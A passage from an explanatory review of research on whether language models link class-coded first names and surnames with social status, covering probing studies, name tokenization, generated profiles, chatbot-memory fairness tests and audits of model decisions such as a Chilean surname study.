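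Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also traced some associations to OLMo's training text, which its makers have published. They sampled 10 billion tokens and used GPT-5 to label the gender of people in passages about particular jobs and sports. The share of women in those passages correlated with the gender OLMo inferred, at 0.795 for jobs and 0.776 for sports. This supports the idea that associations come from patterns in the text, though a correlation can't prove it. They didn't repeat this analysis for class or for names. None of these studies counted how often a name such as Kayleigh appears near mentions of council flats in training text and compared that count with a model's activations.

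### When the user never mentions class

Hobbies and habits can suggest a class too. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on short introductions in which users either stated a characteristic, such as high or low socioeconomic status, or stated none. They then ran the probes on conversations with six further rounds about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. In each conversation, the topics were either all neutral or matched stereotypes of one group, such as people with low status having friends who joke about them being lazy.

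In Google's Gemma 2, stereotypes of high status raised the share of readings in which the probe placed the user in the high group from 19.3% to 66.1%. Stereotypes of low status raised the share for the low group less, from 77.0% to 85.8%, because the probe mostly chose "low" even when the topics were neutral. The 85.8% figure alone would make their effect look large. In Meta's Llama 3.1 and in OLMo 2, the probe never placed these users in either group.

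In a second test, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model assigned to "high" and "low" as descriptions of the user. Like the probe, this test detected a shift in Gemma but not in Llama. But in OLMo, "low" was the more probable label in 76.8% of conversations with low-status stereotypes and only 31.2% of neutral ones, a shift that the probe had missed. A negative probe result is therefore weak evidence that a model has made no inference about the user.

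The methods also give different results on how readily models infer class from everyday cues, possibly in part because their probes have different options. Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes had a "no information" option, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's class probes place every user somewhere between poor and rich, even one who has only mentioned a bicycle. A ranking of users on such a scale can be accurate even if the model encodes very little about anyone's class.

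### How well the models rank names

In the larger of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's two name tests, imaginary users introduced themselves with one of the 50 most common American first names for each sex, or with one of the 50 most common surnames among Black or white Americans. Magistral's probes distinguished the sexes with an AUC of 0.989 and the races with an AUC of 0.984. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran no equivalent test for class.

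The evidence on class comes from the smaller test, which reused the words from Kozlowski and colleagues' survey. The imaginary users mentioned each word in ten different messages (for example, "My name's Connor, nice to meet you"). The researchers then checked how often the probe and the human raters put two names in the same order. The older result for word vectors is included for comparison.

| Model | Class | Gender | Race |
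|---|---|---|---|
| Google News word vectors | 86.4% | 95.2% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS | 64.7% | 81.2% | 100% |
| Magistral | 70.6% | 81.3% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 | 58.8% | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3 | 94.1% | 87.5% | 85.7% |

Class is the weakest of the three in GPT-OSS, Magistral and OLMo, as in the word vectors, but it is the strongest in Qwen.

None of the class figures deserves much confidence. The four percentages for the newer models correspond to 11, 12, 10 and 16 out of 17, so the test must have used about 17 pairs. Random guessing would get 11 or more right about one time in six. Qwen's lead over GPT-OSS is only five pairs, and the pairs aren't independent. They all draw on the same seven names, so one badly placed name could spoil several pairs.

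Race complicates the results further. Three of the seven names are distinctively Black and four are distinctively white, which makes 12 mixed pairs. If the raters placed the white names higher in class, as people did in Crabtree and colleagues' surveys, a model that picked up only on race could get up to 12 of the 17 pairs right, more than GPT-OSS did. Qwen got 16 right, which race alone can't easily explain, though race and a few lucky guesses could. A proper test would need dozens of names of the same race, and birth records showing the class of the families who chose them. Researchers can also ask a model directly how much status a surname suggests, which allows much longer lists of names.

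### Spelling, rarity and tokens

A model can learn about a name only from the text in which it appears, so rare names are harder to learn. Kozlowski and colleagues could not obtain vectors for two of the seven names, Aaliyah and Shanice, from books from 2000 to 2012 because the names were too rare in them. When a rare name does get a vector, the vector is likely to be unstable. Kozlowski and colleagues recommend splitting a large text into parts and training a separate model on each. A common word used in consistent contexts will have a similar position in every model, while the position of a rare word can change radically from one model to the next. A few news stories about one notorious person can therefore change a rare name's vector far more than a common name's.

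A name's rarity also affects how the model represents it. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, usually builds its vocabulary from letter sequences that are frequent in a large sample of text. A common name tends to get its own token, and the model can store what it learns about the name in that token's vector. A rare name is more often split into several tokens, and the model has to assemble its meaning from these pieces, which also occur in other words.

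In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted how many first names are a single token. Emily can be one token, for example, while a tokenizer may split Emilee into "Emi" and "lee". They collected 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida's voter register, and ran them through the tokenizers of 12 models. Some of the tokenizers were the same, so there were eight distinct patterns. Only 23,095 names, fewer than 5%, were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. DeepSeek's tokenizer had the fewest single-token names, with 4,998, and Aya's had the most, with 20,020.

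The voter register also records race and sex, so Nayeem and Rafiei could compare groups. They selected 7,469 fairly common names held mostly by people of one race and one sex. Of the names typical of white people, 47.2% were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those typical of Black people. The figure was 49.8% for men's names and 25.7% for women's. They then estimated the effect of each characteristic with the others held constant.

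| Characteristic of the name | Adjusted odds ratio for being a single token | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More common (by one standard deviation, log scale) | 2.94 | 2.74–3.15 |
| Longer (by one standard deviation) | 0.51 | 0.48–0.55 |
| Men's rather than women's | 3.36 | 2.98–3.78 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander rather than white | 1.55 | 1.26–1.91 |
| Hispanic rather than white | 0.47 | 0.41–0.55 |
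| Black rather than white | 0.42 | 0.36–0.50 |

The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. If a white name has a 50% chance of being a single token, its odds are 1. A similar Black name has odds of 0.42, or about a 30% chance. The adjustment is imperfect because it uses how common a name is among Florida voters, while a tokenizer depends on how common it is in text. Men's names may be more likely to be single tokens because people write more about men.

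### Whole names and split names inside the model

Nayeem and Rafiei next asked whether the split changes what a model computes. They formed 200 pairs of names, 25 for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. One name in each pair was a single token in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, and the other was two or three tokens in all three. The names in a pair were about equally common and equally long. They used half of the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to take it.

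The models received identical evidence about a candidate under each name, followed by the start of a sentence, "In one adjective, [NAME] seems". Partway through the layers, the researchers read off how probable various adjectives were and combined them into a score:

S = Σ P(adjective) × weight(adjective).

For a fellowship application, "excellent" had a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. The single-token name scored higher on average in all four settings, by 0.131 for the fellowship, 0.072 for a job, 0.059 for medical concern and 0.051 for a loan. The fellowship gap corresponds to about 2.7 percentage points more probability on the favourable adjectives.

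These averages come almost entirely from one model. The fellowship gap was 0.366 in Qwen, 0.026 in Llama and 0.001 in Ministral. In a wider set of eight models, 23 of the 32 averages were positive, so the pattern isn't unique to Qwen, but its size and sometimes its direction depend on the model. The pairs also can't isolate the effect of the split, as Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge, because nobody knows how often each name appeared in the models' training text. A whole name may score higher just because the training text contained more about the people who have it.

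The study has no class labels. Its results are about race and sex, so applying them to class-coded spellings is an inference, though there are some grounds for it. Unusual respellings of common names are more likely to be split into several tokens, and if working-class parents choose them more often, their children's names will tend to be split more often too. Gaddis also found that the most recognisably Black names often come from the least educated families, so part of the racial gap may be related to class. But splitting doesn't follow class in any simple way. Kevin was hugely popular with working-class French parents, and a name that common is likely to be a single token. Aliénor, a favourite of the educated, is rare enough that many tokenizers would probably split it. Settling the question would require running the same analysis on names with a known class, such as those in New York's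 birth records, which include the mother's education.

### Why activations don't settle how a model behaves

A difference in the middle layers can disappear or reverse before the model produces a word. When Nayeem and Rafiei computed the same adjective scores at the models' final output, the fellowship gap was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the job gap had reversed, from 0.072 in favour of single-token names to 0.100 in favour of split ones.

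Gemma's shift towards high status didn't show up in its answers either. When Neplenbroek and colleagues had users ask about their own socioeconomic status, or ask for advice where it was relevant, Gemma never named the stereotyped group, and Llama and OLMo did so in at most 2.4% of answers. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers searched the answers for keywords and would have missed a model that recommended cheaper shops or used simpler words without mentioning class.

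Changing the activations is a stronger test than reading them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added the probe's class direction to the activations, in varying amounts, while the model guessed whether a user lived in Manhattan or the South Bronx. Its guesses shifted accordingly, so a model can use this direction. But the researchers chose how much of the direction to add and asked a question that invites a stereotype, so the experiment doesn't show whether the name Kayleigh changes the activations enough to alter the score of a job application. Their tests of ordinary recommendations, for careers and sports, varied only signs of gender.

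Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, came closer to connecting models' activations with their outputs. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about the user's race, gender or age, and had five models recommend films after each. For every pair, they measured how much the hints changed the activations and the recommendations. When the hints suggested that a user was Black, the correlation between the two changes ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across models. When they suggested that a user was white, no model changed its recommendations significantly. Removing the direction associated with the hints from the activations often reduced their effect, which suggests that the direction helped cause it. Yan and colleagues tested neither names nor class, but the same design would suit a comparison of two job applications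 that differ only in a class-coded name.

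## What models write about, and to, people with different names

A name can affect a chatbot's writing in two situations. If someone asks for a story about a woman called Kayleigh, the chatbot has to invent her job, her home and her taste in music. Or Kayleigh may be the user, and if the chatbot has saved her name from an earlier conversation, it may give her different answers than it would give Charlotte. Researchers have tested both situations, but most chose names that signal race, gender or age. The main exception is an experiment with French first names.

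### Invented lives for a hundred French names

*More than Gender-Bias*, a set of slides from 2024 by the sociologist Gilles Bastin, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT invented profiles of French people. Each request gave a first name, an age and a town and asked for realistic information about that person. ChatGPT filled in a form with the person's job, income, education, social origin, marital status, hobbies and tastes in music, films and sport, as well as their partner's age, job, income and education. The 100 names, 53 towns and four ages allowed 21,200 combinations, and the final collection contains 18,262 profiles.

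Bastin divided the names into four status groups, each defined by a range of percentages. The percentages are probably Coulmont's figures for the share of candidates with each name who earn the top grade in the baccalauréat.

| Status group | Percentage | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Under 5% | Kevin, Jordan, Karim, Cynthia, Kelly |
| Lower middle | 5–10% | Nicolas, Thomas, Laura, Manon |
| Upper middle | 10–15% | Pierre, Antoine, Camille, Mathilde |
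| Upper | Over 15% | Gaspard, Augustin, Adèle, Diane |

This experiment varied class itself, although class still overlaps with family origin. Twenty-two of the names suggest North African origins, and none of them is in the top group. But Bastin listed those names separately, so readers can compare Kevin and Jordan with Gaspard and Augustin, four names that don't suggest a North African family.

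Bastin concludes that ChatGPT was good at predicting the social patterns behind education and marital status. It was much worse at representing French society as a whole, because it invented mostly managers and professionals, with incomes well above the real ones. A model can put people in the right order and still place them all too high. For example, if it gave a typical Augustin €80,000 a year and a typical Kevin €60,000, the order would be plausible, but both would earn far more than most French people do.

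A model that reproduces the link between names and education will often be wrong about individuals, because a name is only a rough indicator of someone's origin. If a model instead turns almost everyone into a manager, cleaners and warehouse workers hardly appear in what it writes. Bastin compares this absence with what media sociologists call the symbolic "annihilation" of groups that newspapers and television rarely show. He adds that language models may reach more people than those media, and that their stories and articles can become training text for later models.

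It is uncertain how much of this is due to names. Bastin's conclusion covers profiles that also varied in age and town, both of which are strongly associated with education and marital status. The name alone may have made a much smaller difference.

Bastin also tested how one detail in a profile can affect the others. He asked GPT-4o mini to describe the personality of a man called Omar living in France, and changed only Omar's situation. The model described him as inspiring and dedicated when he was a professor, humble and hardworking when he was a restaurant employee, and down-to-earth when he was a farm worker. So if a name makes a model more likely to choose a certain job, it may indirectly change the rest of the profile.

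*The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations* supports the second half of that argument. It is based on interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and the companion chatbot Replika, which played characters such as humanities professors, construction workers and hairdressers. The characters' tastes and lifestyles differed systematically by class. But the interviewers set each character's class through a job, so the interviews can't show whether a name would have had the same effect.

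### Wealth and poverty by name

Other researchers have studied class as an outcome. They gave models names that signal race or gender and looked at how rich or poor the people with those names were in the models' writing.

Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi (2024), in *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, did this with four models that are now old: BERT, GPT-2, and small versions of Falcon and Llama 2. They used ChatGPT to help write 50 sentences about money, such as one on how a group of people is often seen in the property market, and reworded them to make 843. They then put different people into each sentence and compared the probabilities of nine words for being poor and nine for being rich:

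poverty association ratio = P(poor words) / [P(poor words) + P(rich words)].

A ratio of 0.5 means the two sets of words are equally probable, and a higher ratio means a stronger link with poverty. Neutral phrases such as "these people" had a ratio of about 0.60 in Falcon and Llama 2, so 0.5 is not a natural baseline. The table compares the ratios for names with those for labels that state race and gender, such as "white man".

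| Group | Falcon, names | Falcon, labels | Llama 2, names | Llama 2, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.436 | 0.341 | 0.429 | 0.394 |
| White women | 0.438 | 0.404 | 0.413 | 0.462 |
| Non-white men | 0.478 | 0.603 | 0.463 | 0.589 |
| Non-white women | 0.524 | 0.677 | 0.510 | 0.665 |

Both models linked the names of non-white women most strongly with poverty. But names made much less difference than labels. In Falcon, the gap between white men and non-white women was 0.088 for names and 0.336 for labels, and in Llama 2 it was 0.081 and 0.271. This may be partly because the models did not always connect a name with the intended group. When Arzaghi and colleagues asked the models which race a name suggested, Falcon was right 74% of the time and Llama 2 83%.

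BERT's ratios for the labels hardly differed between groups, but it may have been too poor at the task to reveal a bias. It was the worst of the four models at preferring a financial word to an irrelevant one such as "apple".

In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four newer models write profiles that included a person's class. They signalled race, gender or age with either a name or an explicit description. The table shows the class GPT-4o mini gave to people with names typical of four groups, with 50 profiles per group.

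| Names typical of | Upper class | Middle class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| Black people | 6% | 44% | 50% |
| Hispanic people | 0% | 54% | 46% |
| Asian people | 0% | 72% | 28% |

The difference between 44% and 50% is only three profiles and could easily be due to chance. The gap between Asian and Black names is more likely to be real. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote fewer lower-class profiles: six of those with Black names (12%), two of those with white names (4%) and none of those with Asian or Hispanic names.

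When the request stated that a person was Black, GPT-4o mini made the person lower class in 14% of profiles, compared with 50% when the request used a Black name. The names may have suggested low status as well as race, as they do to many Americans. Or the model may have avoided the stereotype when the request mentioned race openly. Wang and colleagues did not choose names by class, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

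Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini described almost nobody as upper class, while Bastin found that managers were heavily represented. These findings may both be right, because a model could easily describe a well-paid manager as middle class. Bastin asked for jobs and incomes in France, whereas Wang and colleagues asked for a class and compared the answers with American statistics.

A more serious problem is that the profiles are odd. GPT-4o mini made 80% of the people with white names Jewish, and 93% of the men it invented from names gay or bisexual. Few Americans would guess this about strangers with those names, so the profiles can't simply reflect common stereotypes. Perhaps the model's training favoured diversity in fictional characters, which could also have affected the class it gave them.

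### Which names a model chooses

Models also pick names when they write. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) tested these choices in five small models that people can run on their own hardware. They wrote 30 sentences with a gap for a name, about events such as a 45th birthday or the start of high school, and asked the models which of two names fitted better. The names came from the 500 most common American names for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s. Each model gave 60,000 answers.

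All five models tended to prefer the more popular name, but the order of the names mattered more. Depending on the model, the first name was between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to be chosen as the second. Putting the more popular name second made the second name between 1.04 and 3.2 times as likely to be chosen. Bhetwal and colleagues also report an overall preference for names typical of white people, though two of the models leaned slightly the other way. The exact figures need some caution because the paper's list of models and its table of results give different sizes for Llama and Gemma.

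This experiment varied popularity, age, gender and race, but not class. Popularity is a poor substitute for class, as the history of Kevin in France shows. Every name was in a top 500, so the results give no evidence about rare names, whether aristocratic ones or unusual respellings. The number of tokens in a name made no visible difference, but a wider range of names might give a different result.

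### A name in the chatbot's memory

According to Arzaghi and colleagues, an early study by Shen and colleagues in 2022 found that adding the user's name to a request could change the price level of the restaurants a language-based system suggested. Chatbots with a memory make this more relevant, because users no longer have to mention their name each time.

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, studied how stored names affected six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of conversations. "First-person fairness" means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone whose loan or job application is being assessed. The researchers worked at OpenAI, so they could analyze real conversations, but outsiders can't reproduce that analysis.

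The researchers had a model answer the first message of a conversation twice, once with a typical woman's name in its memory, such as Ashley, and once with a typical man's name, such as Anthony. They excluded messages that already revealed the user's name, gender or race. GPT-4o then compared the two answers, without being told which name went with which, and judged whether giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. It judged every pair again in the opposite order, because language models often favour an answer based on its position.

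Hiding the names from the judge turned out to be important. In earlier versions, GPT-4o was told which group each answer was for, and it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often made the same judgment after the researchers swapped the groups, even though the two judgments couldn't both be right.

Chatbots vary their answers even when nothing in the request changes, so some pairs will look stereotyped by accident. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the pairs that went the other way:

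score = P(harmful stereotype) − P(reverse stereotype).

One example is a request for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects about half the time for Ashley and 5% of the time for Anthony. If the judge counts education for her and engineering for him as a harmful stereotype, the score is the probability of that pair (0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475) minus the probability of the reverse (0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025), or 0.45. If both names got education projects half the time, each probability would be 0.25 and the score would be zero.

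### How often the answers differed

Such clear cases were rare. GPT-4o mini's average score for gender was around 0.2% or less in all nine areas of use, including education, employment, health and law. Open-ended writing produced the most stereotypes. The worst score was roughly 2%, for stories by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Much of the bias seems to have disappeared late in training. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards preferred answers, and found that bias scores fell to about a fifth of their earlier level. Before that stage, when users named Melissa and Anthony asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o mini gave Melissa a ratio of adults to infants and Anthony an answer about chromosomes. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

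To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers had paid workers from many countries rate about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison, with 40 workers rating each pair. The table shows how well GPT-4o's ratings matched the workers' average.

| Comparison | Correlation with people | Same direction as people |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
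| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The judge was therefore good at recognising gender stereotypes that people consider harmful, but it was less reliable for race, and there is little reason to trust its scores for Hispanic names. Judges based on Llama and Claude were not much better overall. A judge might not do well on class, where the stereotypes may be subtler, such as recommending an apprenticeship to Kayleigh and a university course to Charlotte.

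GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's answers in 100,000 random conversations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. The average ratings for women's and men's names differed by less than 0.1%. The largest difference between racial groups was 0.15%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In a sample this large, these results are good evidence that a stored name made little difference to average quality as GPT-4o measures it. They are weaker evidence about any one kind of request, because an average over all conversations could hide an effect limited to career advice, for example.

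Answers of equal quality can still differ in style. When GPT-4o compared answers for a woman's name and a man's name, it rated the woman's as using more general, layman-friendly language 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The man's tended to be more technical. These differences are small, and GPT-4o's ratings of features such as simple language matched people's ratings only weakly.

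The experiment varied gender and race, not class. Its list of white names includes Misty, Cody and Dustin as well as Meredith, Graham and Stuart, which may well suggest different classes to many Americans. If the models treated these names differently, averaging over the list would have hidden the difference. The same method could test class with lists of names from families of known class, but the judge would need a new check.

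The results also can't be carried over to decisions about people. Eloundou and colleagues mixed 18,900 real chat messages with the same number of test prompts about decisions such as loans and housing. A program that sorted them into two groups by similarity of meaning separated the chat messages from the test prompts, with at least 99.7% in the right group. A model that treats Ashley and Anthony alike when they ask for a recipe may still score their job applications differently.

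### Other cues, other conclusions

A stored name is only one way for a chatbot to get information about a user. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four cues to race:

- a first name in the chatbot's memory, such as Tyrone
- an earlier conversation with someone of that race
- an explicit note in the memory that the user is Black or white
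- a request rewritten in African American English, which they compared with the original in standard English.

They also tested gender, with every cue except dialect.

The study used 14.8 million prompts and three models: Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and GPT-5.2. Users asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether someone was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on race or gender. Salary prompts, for instance, already gave the job, city, education and experience. The models had to reply with yes, no or a number, which made the answers easy to compare but left out differences in tone and explanation.

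For every request, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much each cue changed the model's answer compared with its answer without a cue. They then measured how similar these changes were across requests.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, a name and an explicit label | 0.84 |
| Same race, an earlier conversation and other cues | about 0.7 |
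| African American English and other cues for Black users | 0.49 |
| Black names and white names | 0.99 |

In the last row, adding any name changed the answers, and in almost the same way whether the name was typical of Black or white people. A test for class bias should therefore compare Kayleigh with Charlotte rather than with a user who has no name, because part of the difference between a named and an unnamed user would come from the extra line in the memory.

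A correlation of 0.99 does not rule out bias, however. If white names raised three salary recommendations by $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, and Black names raised them by $500, $1,500 and $2,500, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though every Black user got $500 less. Tonneau and colleagues checked for this by dividing the average result for Black users by the average for white users. When names signalled race, this ratio was usually close to 1, so the averages differed little. Dialect and explicit labels produced a difference more often.

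In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, the model favoured Black users on at least one cue and white users on another, and the two results were too far apart to be explained by chance. Cues for gender also gave conflicting results in eight of the nine. Overall, 32.4% of the results for race went in the opposite direction to the majority of cues. Results based on names rarely did so, but those based on dialect did in six of nine cases.

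One reason for these contradictions is that some cues signal race more clearly than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify the user's race, it recognised 99.3% of Black users from an explicit label, but only 8.6% to 35.6% from a name, depending on the list, 9.7% from dialect and fewer than 2% from an earlier conversation. The model's guess predicted its advice better than the race the researchers had tried to signal. Its salary recommendations differed by $1,239 between users it guessed were Black and those it guessed were white. The difference by intended race was only $238 and was not statistically significant.

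The other reason is that the cues convey more than race. Rewriting a request in dialect changes its grammar and vocabulary, and an earlier conversation adds length and new topics. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice, so OLMo must have responded to the wording itself.

Tonneau and colleagues point out that names also carry other signals, including socioeconomic status. They recommend using several realistic cues, reporting results for each separately, and checking beforehand what else each cue might suggest. They did not vary class, but their advice applies equally to it. A person's class can show in their name, their sociolect, or a mention of their job or education, and a chatbot may react differently to each.

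## Whether class-coded names change a model's decisions

Researchers can run correspondence audits on language models, as they do on employers, to check whether a model that links a name with a class also decides differently because of that link. Most such audits have studied race and gender, but one from August 2026 used surnames that signal class in Chile.

### Thirty Chilean surnames

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models on 30 surnames. Ten are associated with the Chilean elite, ten are common, and ten were chosen only because they are rare. Chile suits such a test because its surnames clearly signal class. Bro and Mendoza, whose work the study builds on, found in records of more than four million Santiago residents that high-status surnames form a distinct cluster, concentrated in elite neighbourhoods.

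The rare surnames serve as a control. Elite surnames are often rare too, so a model might treat them differently from common ones only because they are unfamiliar. If it links elite surnames with high status much more strongly than it does other rare surnames, rarity can't be the whole explanation.

To measure status associations, Abdullah X gave the models only a surname and asked how prestigious the person's university was and what type of secondary school they attended. One version forced the model to divide 100 probability points among outcomes ranked by status, while the other also let it answer that a surname is not enough to tell.

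Abdullah X generated 192 profiles of people seeking a university place, a job, a research fellowship or legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence and had a reference score calculated by a fixed rule. Every model scored every profile three times: without a name, with an elite surname and with a common one. The evidence was identical each time, so a consistent difference between the elite and common versions would show that the surname affected the decision. Smaller sets of prompts used the rare surnames, moved the name into the file's metadata, or left out the instructions on how to weight the evidence.

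### Strong associations, similar scores

The table shows the difference between elite surnames and the other groups. A positive number means elite surnames received more points for high-status outcomes or a higher decision score.

| Model | Status points, elite minus common | Status points, elite minus rare | Decision score, elite minus common | Same difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
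| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | +61.85 | −0.010 | −0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +49.85 | +0.052 | +0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | +43.25 | −0.068 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | +45.35 | −1.365 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | +39.25 | +0.536 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | +8.75 | −0.026 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +10.50 | +0.146 | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | +7.85 | −1.266 | −0.034 |

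The association between elite surnames and high-status outcomes was statistically significant in seven of the eight models when elite surnames were compared with common ones, and in all eight when they were compared with rare ones, so rarity can't explain it. Gemini gave high-status outcomes 62 more points out of 100 for an elite surname than for a common one, but its decision scores for the two groups differed by only 0.01 points.

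When the models could decline to infer status from a surname, DeepSeek, Qwen and both GPT models always declined. Gemini inferred status from every elite surname and no others, while Claude did so from every elite surname, 45% of common ones and 70% of rare ones. GPT-5.4 Mini still showed a strong association between surnames and status when it had to answer.

Adding a name to a profile lowered Qwen's scores by 2.74 points for elite surnames, 3.28 for common ones and 5.81 for rare ones. Because all three groups lost points, this looks like a reaction to the presence of a name rather than to class.

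### How small is small enough?

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real effect. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect big enough to matter, using a threshold the researcher sets in advance. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of people with back pain, who start to feel "slightly better" when their pain rating falls by about 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. A treatment that changes the rating by less may not be worth having.

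The usual method consists of two one-sided tests. For a mean difference M between paired scores and a margin of Δ in either direction, the formulas in *Equivalence Tests*, a practical guide to the method, become

t_L = (M + Δ) / (SD / √N) and t_U = (M − Δ) / (SD / √N),

where SD is the standard deviation of the paired differences and N is the number of pairs. A high enough t_L rules out effects below −Δ, and a low enough t_U rules out effects above Δ. In a large sample, the usual thresholds are about 1.65 and −1.65, and the data must pass both tests.

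Abdullah X set the margin at 0.10 standard deviations of a model's scores, which is about 2.8 points for GPT-5.4 Mini. The model scored elite surnames 1.365 points lower on average, with a standard error (the SD / √N in the formulas) of about 1.3, so t_L is roughly 1.1 and t_U roughly −3.1. The data therefore rule out an advantage of 2.8 points for elite surnames, but not a disadvantage of that size, so the model fails the test.

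Five models passed: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral and Qwen. GPT-5.4 Nano failed because its scores, like GPT-5.4 Mini's, were too noisy. Llama was the only model with a statistically significant difference (p = 0.040), and it favoured elite surnames. With eight models, though, there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result even if none of them is biased.

A margin of 0.10 standard deviations can matter in a competitive selection. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and an employer interviews the top 10% of applicants. If one group's scores average 0.10 standard deviations higher, the employer would invite about 11.9% of that group, a rate nearly a fifth higher than for the others. The five models that passed had differences between −0.021 and +0.031, much smaller than the margin, so this is mainly a reason for future audits to choose a margin that suits the decision.

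### What the correlation can and can't show

Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the size of the decision effect was 0.201 (p = 0.633). Eight models are too few to show that the two are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction. An equivalence test would fail even with a margin of 0.5, which *Equivalence Tests* lists as the benchmark for a large correlation.

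The figure also depends on the units. It uses raw decision scores, but scores from Llama and DeepSeek span a much narrower range than those from the other models. Recalculating it with the standardised differences in the table's last column gives about −0.19.

A finer comparison used 80 combinations, ten pairs of elite and common surnames in each of eight models, and found a correlation of 0.065 (p = 0.565) between the strength of the association and the size of the decision effect. This is better evidence against a strong link, although the same ten pairs recur in every model. The results for individual models are more convincing. Gemini and Claude had the two strongest associations but almost no decision effect, which shows that a strong association does not necessarily change a decision.

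Abdullah X had planned to repeat the prompts, try an English-language version and compare two providers of DeepSeek, but cancelled these checks because spending had reached $7.10, above the $6.75 limit for starting them. The results therefore come from one run, and their variation between runs is unknown.

### When the evidence is thin

The Chilean profiles gave the models plenty of relevant evidence. Gemini's scores matched the ranking from the fixed rule almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.996 and an average error of 1.43 points. A surname is unlikely to have much effect when a model is in effect adding up four pieces of evidence. A real employer may give a model a short letter and ask whether the applicant seems promising, which leaves more room for a stereotype to influence the answer.

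The prompts without a scoring rubric test part of this concern. Mistral gave elite surnames 0.98 points more (p = 0.018), but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple testing, which is needed because some of many comparisons will look significant by chance (adjusted p = 0.143). No other model's difference was significant after correction either. But these prompts removed only the weights and kept all the evidence, so they don't show what happens when a model has very little information about someone.

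Older research on race and gender suggests that a name alone can greatly affect a model's answers. In *What's in a Name?* (2025, first released in 2024), Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked GPT-4 for advice about people with 40 different names. The requests covered what to offer someone for a bicycle, a car or a house, what salary to propose, and who would win a chess match or an election. They collected 168,000 responses, 100 for each name in each of 42 versions of the requests. Names associated with white men generally received the most favourable results, and names associated with Black women the least favourable.

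They also varied how much information the prompt gave. When it gave only the seller's name, GPT-4 suggested much lower opening offers for a bicycle or car if the name was typical of Black people. Adding the make and model reduced the gap, and adding a market valuation, such as $500 for the bicycle, made the offers almost identical. For a house, however, adding a description without a valuation created a racial gap, and some answers included the explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

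Salinas and colleagues included the purchases to test for stereotypes about socioeconomic status, but they varied race and gender, not class. They also chose the names that people most reliably recognise as Black or white, and such Black names tend to come from less educated families. Class may therefore account for part of the gap. A comparable test that used elite and common surnames and gave almost no other information about the person would be more informative than another set of detailed profiles.

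### Other surnames, other results

*Algorithmic Inheritance* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on hiring, leadership appointments and loans, using elite and ordinary surnames from two countries and invented variants that sound like them. Its subtitle states the opposite conclusion to the Chilean study's: "Surname Bias in AI Decisions Reinforces Intergenerational Inequality". The finding covers one small, older model and doesn't show how others behave, but the Chilean study can't rule out bias in that model.

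*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring with Indian names, created 80 versions of each CV by combining surnames with 40 men's and 40 women's first names. Surname category had no statistically significant association with scores or shortlisting, but the scores of individual versions could differ sharply. An applicant's name could therefore lower her score even if her group's average score was unaffected.

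### Recent audits of race and gender

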